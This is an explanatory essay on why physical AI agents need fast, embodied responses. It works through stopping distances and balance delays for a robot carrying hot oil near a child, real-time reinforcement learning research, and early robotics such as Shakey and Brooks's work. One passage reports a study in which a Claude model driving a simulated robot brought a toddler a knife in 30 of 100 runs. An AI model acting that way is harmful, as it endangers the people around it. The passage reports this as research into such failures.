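# Embodiment and real-time cognition as requirements for artificial agents that act in physical environments

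## What embodiment, coupling and real time mean for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Most agents in use today do this with text, code and web pages, while some use motors. An agent has *embodiment* if it has a physical body with sensors (such as cameras and touch sensors) and actuators (such as wheels, arms and grippers) through which it and the world affect each other. A warehouse robot has embodiment, unlike a chatbot.

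People have long disputed whether a machine with a body needs a different sort of mind from a chatbot. For much of the twentieth century, cognitive scientists treated thinking as the processing of abstract symbols, and perception and movement as peripheral to it. Researchers in embodied cognition suggested instead that thinking may still depend on the systems that control the body, since animals had to move long before they had abstract problems to solve. The dispute has recently become practical. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now rank first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

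### A pan of oil and a child

A household robot carries a pan of hot oil across a kitchen at 0.5 metres per second, a slow walk. A child steps out one metre ahead. If the robot keeps going and the child stands still, it will reach the child in two seconds. The robot has less than two seconds to decide what to do, because it also needs time to slow down gradually. If it stopped abruptly, the oil would keep moving.

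This is a *real-time* situation because the world keeps changing while the agent computes, so a correct action that comes too late fails. *Latency* is the time from an event to the agent's response. People often mistake it for the *control rate*, which is the number of actions the agent issues per second. If the robot sends its motors 50 commands a second but computes each one from a camera image that is one second old, its control rate is high but its latency is at least a second. In that second, it travels half the distance to the child.

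A robot runs in a *closed loop* when it senses the results of each action and uses them to correct the next, as when it feels a pan tilt and levels it. *Continuous coupling* is a stricter condition, in which agent and environment influence each other constantly, with no pauses for separate sensing, planning and acting. A robot that looks, plans for half a second, moves and then looks again has a closed loop but is not continuously coupled.

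Designers often divide the work between a *slow layer*, which takes seconds or longer to reason and plan, and a *fast layer*, which turns current sensor readings into movement many times a second. In the kitchen, the slow layer decides to move the oil to the table, and the fast layer keeps the pan level on the way. The fast layer is often a *robot policy*, a trained network that maps sensor readings, and often an instruction, to movements. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Many policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements for the robot to execute. If the child appears just after a chunk begins, the robot will finish the chunk before responding unless something interrupts it.

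Two mechanisms can respond sooner than a planner can. A *reflex* is a response that a trigger sets off directly, without deliberation. For example, when something appears within a set distance, the arm draws the pan in and the wheels slow. A *safety filter* is a fast check on a movement proposed elsewhere. It changes the movement as little as possible to keep the agent within set limits. It might let the robot continue towards the table but cap its speed near a person.

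*Internal embodiment* means that an agent has bodily states, such as energy or damage, that it must monitor and regulate. If a technician swaps a robot's battery every night, the robot has a body but very little internal embodiment, because it doesn't have to manage its own energy. *Value learning* means inferring what people want from what they do, say or correct. For example, when a parent tells the robot to keep hot pans away from the playroom door, it infers that it should keep hot kettles away too.

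### Chess waits and a kitchen does not

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) formalizes the difference between turn-based and real-time interaction. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward, usually describes a task by its states, its actions, a reward and a rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state. In turn-based interaction, the agent sees state $s_t$ and picks action $a_t$, which takes effect in $s_t$ however long the agent took to choose, just as a chess board stays the same while a player thinks. In real-time interaction, the world moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under the already chosen action $a_t$ while the agent is choosing $a_{t+1}$. The agent therefore bases $a_{t+1}$ on $s_t$, but the action takes effect in $s_{t+1}$. For example, a robot may see an empty doorway and decide to keep going, but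 a child may be in the doorway by the time that decision takes effect.

Ramstedt and Pal also proved that either form can be rewritten as the other. A real-time task becomes turn-based if the state includes the action being carried out, and chess fits the real-time form if the state includes a marker for whose move it is. But the rewriting can hurt performance. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for learning continuous movements, did worse on the real-time versions of the same tasks. Their scheme also gives the agent exactly one time step to decide, which suits a small network better than a language model that takes ten seconds to choose an action.

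*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) deals with longer thinking in an environment that updates at a fixed interval. If the agent has an action ready, the environment applies it; if not, the environment applies a null action. If the interval is long enough, the task becomes turn-based again. Whether a task is real-time therefore depends on the agent's speed relative to the pace of events, which can change within the same kitchen. A robot can think for a minute without consequence when the pan is on the counter and nobody is home, but not when it is carrying the pan and a child is nearby.

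In a game, a null action may only mean that the character stays put. A robot carrying hot oil at half a metre per second has no such neutral option. If no new command arrives, it rolls on, brakes hard or slows gently, and the oil moves differently in each case. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) recommends a preset default behaviour for these moments. For a robot with hot oil, choosing that default is a safety decision that someone has to make before the robot leaves the stove.

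In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two kinds of game. In timed versions of the board games Go and Hex, the board stays still while the player's clock runs down, as in speed chess. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the scene itself moves. Thinking has a drawback in both kinds, but only in the moving games does the agent's picture of the world also go out of date while it thinks, which Schneider and colleagues call the stale state problem.

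Simulators can hide the effects of delay. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) describes a typical simulated experiment as six computational steps, with the simulated world advancing during only one of them. On a real robot, time passes during all six, so the agent always acts on delayed information. A robot with a high success rate in a simulator that pauses may therefore choose the right response to a child in its path but carry it out too late.

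### Four claims that people run together

When someone says that a physical agent "needs to be embodied", they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The *timing claim* is that the agent must respond within the deadlines its environment imposes. The *coupling claim* is that its processing must be continuously coupled to the world. The *body claim* is that it must have a body, or have had one, to be competent. The *care claim* is that it must have bodily needs to care about people. These claims are easy to merge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), for example, puts physical limitation, metabolic cost and sensorimotor coupling into one sentence of its embodiment constraint and treats all three as constitutive of intelligence.

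The timing claim holds even for agents without bodies. Schneider and colleagues used the video games Frogger and Snake, and measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates as it thinks. A small model trained in versions of the games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward at high time pressure. The same model, trained with the clock running and with fresh observations arriving as it reasoned, lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on. Speed alone wasn't sufficient, since a version that acted almost instantly without reasoning scored low throughout. The timing claim is supported when an agent chooses well if given time but fails otherwise, as happened here. It is undermined for any job that a slow agent does just as well, and there are plenty of those, such as loading a dishwasher. The claim is obviously true of the child and the pan, but how much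 of a robot's day looks like that is an open question.

The coupling claim, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for in the 1980s and 1990s, is harder to pin down because a coupled agent is usually also a fast one. Speed and coupling can occur separately, though. An airbag controller meets a very tight deadline, but it fires once and never corrects itself. Sanding a table by touch has no deadline, yet it may go better if the pressure of the hand changes continuously with what the hand feels. A fair test would hold latency fixed and compare a robot that senses, plans and moves in separate steps with one that does all three continuously. Coupling matters in its own right if the continuous robot still performs better, but if its advantage disappears as the other robot's steps get shorter, the difference was due to timing.

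Some philosophers also defend a bolder thesis, extended cognition, which holds that parts of the environment can belong to the agent's cognitive system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes this from the idea that thinking depends on the body. A designer can leave the question open, because counting the kitchen as part of the robot's mind doesn't change how quickly the robot stops.

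The body claim is worth arguing about when it says that the reasoning part of an agent can't be competent in the physical world unless it has, or once had, a body of its own. The trivial version says only that an agent needs an arm to carry a pan. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a model without a bodily history would do badly. But no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and across 90 attempts at the dishwasher only five dishes ended up in the rack. Each model also had five practice episodes per task and kept its notes, so a defender of the claim could reply that the models had briefly had a body. That reply is weak, though a trial without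 the practice would be a cleaner test.

An agent can need a body without facing a deadline, as when it plays a checkmate on a physical board. Recent progress has been greater in physical ability than in speed. The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, about language models that operate robots as tools, lists high latency between commands among the remaining limits, and Playground also finds that robots are still slow. The claim that an agent needs a body may also be true of one part of an agent and false of another. In 2026 tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Strong evidence for the claim would be a lasting performance gap between two systems with equal latency, only one of which had learned through a body.

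*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that care arises from two conditions: the agent is part of its environment, and it drifts towards terminal states, such as death, unless it acts to prevent this. In the terms used here, that requires internal embodiment. It doesn't follow that the agent must meet deadlines to care, or that it will meet them if it does, since a robot that regulates its own battery might care a great deal about a child and still brake too late, and a robot without needs might brake in time every time. The claim would gain support if agents with needs to regulate looked after people more reliably than otherwise identical agents without them, particularly where helping required a sacrifice. It would lose support if the agents without needs did equally well, or if those with needs put their battery charge ahead of a child's safety.

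### Needed for acting, or needed for intelligence

Much of the writing on embodiment is instead about whether a system without a body could be intelligent at all. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesize that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They point out that the only intelligent agents everyone agrees on have bodies. But those agents also have cells, metabolisms and evolutionary ancestors, and a sample in which every agent has a body can't show whether intelligence requires one. Their definition of an embodied system also includes simulated ones, so a software character in a physics simulator could qualify.

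The essay *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* concedes that whether artificial general intelligence needs a body depends partly on how it is defined. A body seems optional if the standard is a good remote worker, but Steve Wozniak's test requires one, because the machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The Gradient's *AGI is Not Multimodal* argues that embodiment must come first, and counts sensorimotor reasoning and motion planning as parts of human-level intelligence.

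A requirement for acting is more modest and easier to check, because it depends on the job. A robot that carries hot oil where children walk has to respond to the children before it reaches them. This is true however intelligent the robot is, and failing to stop wouldn't show that it lacks intelligence. Muppidi and colleagues write that a perfect action "one moment too late" may be far worse than a good-enough one on time.

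### Why values come into it

Real-time limits affect value learning too, even though what people want doesn't change in two seconds, because an agent that must act before it can reason cannot consult its values at the moment of action. When the child steps out, the robot has no time to work out that a burn matters more than a ruined dinner or an oily floor. Either a person or training must already have put that ranking into the reflex, the default behaviour or the limits of the safety filter. A preference that the robot learned yesterday and stored only in its slow layer will affect its behaviour only after the oil has spilled. Norbert Wiener was already warning in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to correct.

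Even without time pressure, a model can fail to act on its values when it controls a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot they often failed to understand what was around them, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. The model had shown in writing that it knew not to do this, and a faster processor would not have helped it recognise its situation.

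## Working out how fast the agent must respond

Before choosing any hardware or software, a designer can work out how fast a robot must respond. The designer starts with an outcome the robot must avoid, such as a collision or a fall, and works back to the latest moment at which a response would still prevent it.

### Stopping for the child

The robot must come to rest at least 0.3 metres from the child, who appears one metre ahead, so it has 0.7 metres in which to stop. It is moving at $v = 0.5$ m/s. Its wheels could stop it almost at once, but the oil would spill, so suppose it brakes at no more than $a = 1.2$ m/s². At that deceleration, the surface of the oil tilts by about 7 degrees. In a pan 28 centimetres across, this raises the oil at the front edge by 1.7 centimetres, and by more if the robot brakes suddenly and the oil sloshes.

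The distance that the robot needs for braking is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 1.2} \approx 0.10 \text{ m}$$

If the child stands still, that leaves about 0.6 metres for the robot to cover at full speed before it starts to brake. At 0.5 m/s this takes 1.2 seconds, so the robot's latency can be at most 1.2 seconds.

Now suppose that the child walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. Braking takes $v/a = 0.42$ seconds, and in that time the child covers 0.42 metres. Of the original 0.7 metres, only 0.18 are left for reacting, and the two are closing that gap at 1.5 m/s. The robot has 0.12 seconds. In general, for a child who appears at distance $d$ and approaches at speed $u$, with a required clearance $c$, the longest acceptable latency is

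$$t_{\max} = \frac{d - c - \dfrac{v^2}{2a} - \dfrac{uv}{a}}{v + u}$$

| Robot's speed | Child appears at | Child stands still | Child walks at 1 m/s | Child runs at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 1.2 s | 0.12 s | no latency is short enough |
| 0.25 m/s | 1 m | 2.7 s | 0.37 s | 0.11 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m | 3.2 s | 0.79 s | 0.31 s |

The deadline is ten times shorter when the child walks than when the child stands still. The robot can't predict which the child will do, so the designer has to plan for at least the walking child. The other rows show ways to meet the deadline without a faster computer. Halving the robot's speed triples the time it has for the walking child, so a robot that slows down at doorways can use a slower computer. Seeing the child a metre earlier helps even more. If the same robot weren't carrying the oil, it might brake at 3 m/s² and would then have 0.33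 seconds.

Each of these times must cover everything from the event to the response. Within 0.12 seconds, the camera must capture an image of the child, software must recognise that something is in the way, a command must reach the wheels, and the brakes must start to slow the robot. Even after the robot stops, a child who keeps walking at 1 m/s will cross the remaining 0.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the robot should have moved the pan out of reach by then.

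### Staying upright

A robot that stands on legs or two wheels has another deadline, even in an empty kitchen. Its body is an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced above its support, and it falls unless something keeps correcting it. A robot on four wheels with a low centre of mass avoids this problem.

Suppose that the robot's mass is concentrated at height $L$ and that it leans by a small angle $\varphi$. Gravity makes the lean accelerate at $(g/L)\varphi$. A common remedy is proportional-derivative feedback, which pushes back in proportion to the lean and to the speed at which the lean is changing. If the correction arrives with a delay $\tau$, then

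$$\ddot{\varphi}(t) = \frac{g}{L}\varphi(t) - k_p\,\varphi(t-\tau) - k_d\,\dot{\varphi}(t-\tau)$$

The designer picks the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$, which set the strength of the two corrections, and needs to know whether any choice of them keeps the robot from falling.

To find out, look for the borderline cases, in which a lean neither dies away nor grows. A steady lean is one such case. Setting all the rates of change to zero gives $k_p = g/L$, so $k_p$ has to be larger than $g/L$ or the feedback won't overcome gravity. The other borderline case is a steady sway at some frequency $\omega$. Substituting $\varphi = e^{i\omega t}$ and solving gives

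$$k_p = \left(\frac{g}{L} + \omega^2\right)\cos(\omega\tau)$$

This is the upper edge of the workable range. Beyond it the corrections are so strong that, arriving late, they push the robot further each time it sways. For slow swaying, $\cos(\omega\tau)$ is close to $1 - \omega^2\tau^2/2$, and so the upper edge is approximately

$$k_p \approx \frac{g}{L} + \omega^2\left(1 - \frac{g\tau^2}{2L}\right)$$

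A workable gain must lie between $g/L$ and this edge. There is room between them only if the bracket is positive, which means

$$\tau < \sqrt{\frac{2L}{g}}$$

The boundary curves come from *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019). *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021), a survey of delayed systems, derives the same limit by a different method.

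For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, the limit is $\sqrt{1.4/9.81} \approx 0.38$ seconds. Taller robots have more time to respond, for the same reason that a broom is easier to balance on a palm than a pencil. The limit also depends slightly on how the mass is distributed. A uniform rod 1.4 metres tall has its centre of mass at the same height, but its limit is 0.44 seconds.

The robot should respond faster than the 0.38-second limit, because at the limit only one exact pair of gains would work, and real motors and sensors are never exact. Kovacs and colleagues calculated that with a delay of about 0.3 seconds and perfect gains, the shortest stick feedback can balance is 0.707 metres long. If $k_p$ may be off by 10%, the shortest stick is 1.665 metres. Applying the same ratio to the robot cuts its limit from 0.38 to about 0.25 seconds, and a 50% allowance would cut it to about 0.13.

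The researchers also tested the theory on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse while the software added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the delay, as the formula predicts. They estimated from how steeply it grew that people's corrections were off by at most 14% on average if all the error lay in judging the stick's angle. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites delays of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for balancing a real stick on a fingertip.

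### Why prediction helps only partly

The limit of $\sqrt{2L/g}$ applies to a controller that reacts to old readings as if they were current. A better controller could estimate the robot's current lean from the last reading and the effects of the commands it has sent since. With a perfect model of the body, perfect readings and no disturbances, this prediction would cancel a delay of any length. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, simulated both kinds of controller and compared them with people balancing a 90-centimetre stick.

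The trouble is that small errors don't stay small. Left alone, a falling body's lean grows as $e^{rt}$, where $r = \sqrt{g/L}$, and an error in the estimated lean grows in the same way. For the 0.7-metre robot, $r$ is about 3.74 per second. Over 0.38 seconds an error grows by a factor of 4.1, which a controller can live with. Now suppose that a reasoning model which took 2.5 seconds to choose each action had to keep the robot upright. Over that time the factor is

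$$e^{3.74 \times 2.5} \approx 11{,}600$$

An error of a thousandth of a degree would grow to almost 12 degrees. The prediction also wouldn't account for a nudge the child gave just after the last reading.

Better software can't overcome this. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, proved that for some frequency of sensor noise the amplification is at least $e^{r\tau}$, whatever the controller. Their $r$ equals $\sqrt{g/L}$ when the base is much heavier than the thing it balances, and is larger otherwise, so a heavy robot on light wheels may be harder to balance than the figures above suggest. Sensor placement also affects the minimum amplification, which rises if a person watches a point low on the stick instead of the top, even though the delay is the same.

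Prediction therefore helps with delays of a few tenths of a second, but not with balancing when the delay is 2.5 seconds. The slow model could still set the destination for a separate balancing controller.

### Agents that learn while the world moves

In the first two cases, the designer can write equations for the physics. Such equations are often unavailable for a robot that learns by trial and reward, so its designer needs another way to work out how much slow responses reduce its performance.

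In the real-time scheme of Ramstedt and Pal, described earlier, the agent's situation at any moment is a pair $(s_t, a_t)$, made up of the state of the world and the action already under way. Both change in the same step:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Including $a_t$ is essential because a robot that is already braking needs a different next command from one that is still rolling, even if the two camera images are identical. This arrangement is mathematically the same as a fixed delay of one step.

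It also explains why the standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, did worse in real time. Soft Actor-Critic learns how much future reward each action leads to. In real time, the action chosen now changes neither the current reward nor the next state of the world, because it takes effect one step later. The algorithm therefore needs two updates to learn what it used to learn in one. Ramstedt and Pal's own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, has this lag built in, so it doesn't have to learn the lag from experience. It learned faster and scored higher on the real-time tasks, and on four of six simulated-robot tasks it beat Soft Actor-Critic running without any delay. The new algorithm also merged two networks into one, and the researchers think this accounts for the extra gain, so the result isn't evidence that delay is harmless.

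For networks too big to choose an action in one step, Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, let the choice take many steps. They measure the cost as *regret*, the reward that an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that acts perfectly at every step, and they prove that it splits into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

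The learning term is the loss from mistakes the agent makes while it is still finding out what works. It exists in turn-based tasks too, and a good learner's loss per second shrinks towards zero. The inaction term is the loss incurred when no new action is ready and the preset default takes over, and it persists however well the agent learns. If the world advances every $\tau_M$ seconds and the agent acts every $\tau_I$ seconds, the default applies for a fraction $1 - \tau_M/\tau_I$ of the time.

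The delay term measures how much performance the agent loses by acting on an old view of the world. Let $p$ be the chance of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, and let $k$ be the number of steps that pass while the agent computes. In the example Riemer and colleagues construct for their proof, an action is out of date with probability $1 - p^k$. With $p = 0.99$ and 60 steps a second, a delay of 0.1 seconds makes 6% of actions out of date, and a delay of 2.5 seconds makes 78% out of date. In a fully predictable world, $p$ is 1 and the agent loses nothing from the delay, because it can work out what the world will look like when its action takes effect.

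### What several copies of a slow model can fix

Suppose a model takes two seconds to choose an action. A robot that runs one copy gets a new command every two seconds. If it runs 40 copies and starts them 50 milliseconds apart, one finishes every 50 milliseconds, so the robot gets 20 commands a second. With enough copies, the robot always has a new command when it needs to act. The starts must be staggered because copies that started together would finish together, and the robot could use only one of their answers.

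But each of those commands is based on an image that is two seconds old. When the child steps out, the copies already running have images of an empty doorway. The first copy to start with an image of the child finishes two seconds later, and by then the others have sent about 40 commands to keep going. Even if the child stood still, the robot would have needed to brake within 1.2 seconds.

Riemer and colleagues tried this on video games running at their normal speed of about 60 frames a second. In Pokémon Blue, an ordinary agent with a network of 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers) acted once every 70 frames, and the default action filled the other 69. Staggered copies got through the game's battles faster. The two agents did about equally well per action, so the copies' advantage came from acting more often. In Tetris, where pieces fall whether or not the player moves, ordinary agents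 with a million or more parameters did no better than random play, while staggered ones still scored.

At a billion parameters, each action came 599 frames late, or about ten seconds. How much delay agents could tolerate depended on how predictable the game was. In the Atari game Krull, which is predictable, they could still beat the human benchmark under significant delay. In Boxing, where the computer opponent moves unpredictably, they struggled to reach human level with a delay of only three frames, a twentieth of a second. A child in a kitchen moves more like the Boxing opponent, so an agent working nearby would probably also need to respond quickly.

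These experiments measure how much delay hurts performance more than how much bigger models help. For Tetris, the researchers gave a standard small network the delay that a bigger one would have had, and they did something similar for the Atari games. Each copy had its own processor, whereas copies sharing one graphics chip would compete for memory. The researchers also doubt that skilled, human-level play would tolerate such long delays as well as their agents' simpler play did.

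A follow-up paper, *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025), addresses the delay itself. It starts from pipelining, in which each layer of a network begins work on the next image as soon as it has passed on the last one, like stations on an assembly line. If each of $N$ layers takes time $\delta$, the network produces an action every $\delta$, but each action is based on an image that is $N\delta$ old. The paper adds shortcuts, called temporal skip connections, that carry fresh information past some of the layers. The newest image then affects the action after a single layer's delay, with only shallow processing, while older images go through the whole network.

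In a comparison of designs, networks with the best shortcuts reached 96% of the undelayed score on simple grid puzzles, 79% on simulated walking robots and 52% on a set of small arcade games. Shortcuts didn't help on the Atari game Boxing, where the score fell from 21.4 without delay to 2.8 in a pipelined network without shortcuts and 2.6 in one with them. On Space Invaders, neither network's score fell. The results for these two Atari games are preliminary and come from three runs each.

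To test whether better training would close the gap, the researchers trained a network with shortcuts to imitate a fast-running simulated robot that had scored about 11,000 without delay. The copy scored 7,590, about the same as a network that had learned from scratch. The better teacher didn't help because the network was limited by how much it could compute in the time available.

### Two ways to misread a specification

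Average latency doesn't show whether the agent will always respond to the walking child in time. A vision system that takes 80 milliseconds on 19 images out of 20 and 500 milliseconds on the other averages 101 milliseconds. That is within the 120 milliseconds available in the walking child example, but the system will still be too late one time in twenty.

The same choice comes up when a designer staggers copies of a model. Riemer and colleagues offer one method that spaces the copies by the longest computing time seen so far, and another that spaces them by the average. If the world advances every 50 milliseconds, the imaginary vision system would need ten copies under the first method and three under the second. The first method produces evenly spaced actions, each delayed as long as the slowest response. The second needs fewer copies, but its timing is irregular. For a robot with hot oil,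 the slowest response should be checked against the deadline under either method. Since nobody can be sure of having seen the slowest response, it makes sense to add a timer that starts gentle braking whenever a command is overdue.

The other mistake is to treat a control rate as a latency. The balancing experiment of Kovacs and colleagues updated every 17 milliseconds (60 times a second), but they measured a delay of about 122 milliseconds between moving the mouse and seeing the result: 64 from the computer and screen, 50 from a filter that smoothed the mouse signal, and 8 from waiting for the next update. A robot with the same lag would have used up the whole allowance for the walking child before it began to decide. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list delays in sensors and motors separately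 from the need to compute actions quickly. A specification should do the same, because designers fix the two problems in different ways.

### Won't faster chips solve this?

Faster hardware would partly solve the problem. A model that takes 2.5 seconds today would need to become only about twice as fast to stop for a child who stands still, and about 21 times as fast for one who walks. Speed helps balance even more because errors grow exponentially during the delay, so halving a delay of 2.5 seconds cuts the growth factor from 11,600 to about 108. Where computation makes up most of the latency, waiting for better hardware may be a reasonable plan.

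Computing time is often only part of an agent's latency. In the balancing experiment, the computer finished its calculations for the stick within a single update. The 50-millisecond filter compared mouse positions from different moments, so it had to wait for those positions however fast the chip was. Brakes and motors also take time to respond. Designers may also use a faster chip to run larger models for longer, which leaves latency unchanged.

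Some deadlines are too short for any chip to meet. In the stopping table, a child who runs at 2 m/s from one metre away gets within 0.3 metres of the robot while it is still moving, even if the robot brakes the instant the child appears. When the robot is travelling at 0.5 m/s, the same happens with any child who approaches faster than about 1.4 m/s. To prevent this, the robot must already be moving more slowly or have seen the child earlier.

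### Tasks with time to spare

Many tasks have loose deadlines. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that some industrial systems need a decision only every few hours, and that in healthcare or advertising months may pass between decisions. But some recommender systems must respond within milliseconds.

A useful test is to ask what happens if the agent does nothing for a while. In Pokémon, nothing happens until the player acts, so a slow player just takes longer to finish. In Tetris, the piece keeps falling, and the player can't take it back once it lands. Similarly, a robot can take its time planning a route before it lifts a pan, but it has to respond quickly while carrying the pan. Some tasks become urgent only after a delay. If oil is left on a lit hob, the robot can take a minute to decide whether to turn down the heat, but it can't take twenty.

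## Deciding what needs continuous coupling to the world

Some researchers argue that an agent in the physical world should stay continuously coupled to it, with no planning stage between its sensors and its motors. When a robot responds too late, they think the fault lies in making it sense, then plan, then act. If they are right, a faster computer would speed up these steps without fixing the design.

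### How Shakey worked, and why it was slow

The classic robot of this kind is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like touch sensors. The vehicle exchanged radio signals with a large stationary computer.

The computer held a model of Shakey's surroundings, made up of about 170 logical statements recording where each box stood, which rooms each door joined and where Shakey was. When someone typed in a goal, such as blocking a doorway with a box, a planning program called STRIPS compared the goal with the model and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If Shakey couldn't perform that action yet, perhaps because it was in the wrong room, getting to the right room became a new goal. Once STRIPS had a complete sequence of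 actions, a program called PLANEX carried them out one at a time.

Shakey responded to its surroundings while carrying out a plan. In one experiment, the researchers put a box in front of a door that Shakey was about to use. A camera picture revealed the box, the software added it to the model, and PLANEX found a route through another room. Shakey also had two reflexes that worked without the planner. It stopped if its push bar lost contact with a box it was pushing, and it wouldn't move while a whisker was touching something.

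Shakey was extremely slow. Its planner, STRIPS, took 3 minutes to plan four actions and 14 minutes to plan seven, though reusing parts of earlier plans cut the 14 minutes to under 5 (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*). Moravec (1998, *Shakey the robot*) wrote that on a very good day Shakey could form and carry out a plan "over a period of hours". Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017, *Shakey*) think it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

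Much of the planning delay came from the hardware. Kuipers and colleagues say that the largest computer the team could have bought from its supplier in 1966 did 250,000 additions a second, while a good desktop machine half a century later did four billion operations a second, 16,000 times as many. Shakey's later computer was faster than the 1966 one, but even if the true ratio is only 1,000, the 14-minute plan would take less than a second. Shakey's record is therefore poor evidence that robots shouldn't plan. But a child walking at 1 m/s would move 85 centimetres while this faster planner worked, and the robot's model would still show the child at the position the camera last recorded.

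### Using the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) argues that a stored description of the world mostly hinders a robot, because it takes work to maintain and goes out of date. The paper proposes that the robot use the world itself instead. For example, a robot that needs to know whether a doorway is clear can look at the doorway and see its current state.

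Brooks also thought that researchers who wrote such descriptions were doing the hardest part of the job for the machine. Shakey's builders, for example, painted the blocks so that the camera could pick out their edges, and the robot's model had categories for rooms, doors, walls and boxes because those were all that mattered in the experiments. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work out for itself that the toy on the floor matters and the pattern on the tiles doesn't, which is a large part of the problem.

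Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, and only a small fraction of that time to add language and expert reasoning. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Language models have since supported only the first claim. They still can't load a dishwasher, as the humanoid trials described earlier showed, but they learned to reason in text without first learning to move.

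Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, with no central model, and they could wander around offices without bumping into people. But looking again has limits too. If the child walks behind the kitchen counter, the camera can't see them, and a robot that relied only on its current image would carry the oil round the corner at full speed. The robot has to remember that a child went behind the counter two seconds ago, and that memory is a small stored description of the world.

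Brooks accepted internal representation more readily than the title of his paper *Intelligence without Representation* suggests. A 2020 retrospective of the same name quotes him noting that critics often took him to be "advocating absolutely no representation". He rejected that reading and objected mainly to complete, central models like Shakey's. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that the trick is to sense the world "appropriately and often enough". The dispute is therefore partly about how often an agent needs to sense the world, which a designer can calculate.

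*Intelligence without Robots* disputes his broader claim that AI research should start from mobile robots. It argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, since an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Whichever view is right, a robot carrying oil through a kitchen still has to act in a physical environment.

### A governor with no measuring stage

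The philosopher Tim van Gelder made his case in a 1995 paper by comparing two ways to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which drives a factory's machines. Its speed drifts when the steam pressure changes or when someone connects another loom.

One way to keep a steam engine at a steady speed is to measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to turn the steam valve, turn it, and repeat. James Watt's eighteenth-century governor controls the speed without these steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the valve, less steam gets in, and the engine slows. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

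Let $\varphi$ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ the speed of the engine. In a simple form, the equations are

$$\ddot{\varphi} = (n\omega)^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - r\dot{\varphi}$$

$$J\dot{\omega} = T(\varphi) - T_{\text{load}}$$

In the first equation, spinning throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction slows them. The gear ratio between engine and spindle is $n$, the arms' length is $l$ and the amount of friction is $r$. In the second, the steam's turning force $T(\varphi)$, which falls as the arms rise, works against the load from the looms. The flywheel's inertia is $J$.

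The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the arms' angle appears in the equation for the engine, so each affects how the other is changing at every moment. Neither equation has a term for taking a measurement or calculating an answer. For example, if the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns once a second, the arms settle at about 60 degrees. If the spindle speeds up by 10% and stays there, they rise to about 66 degrees, closing the valve a little as they rise.

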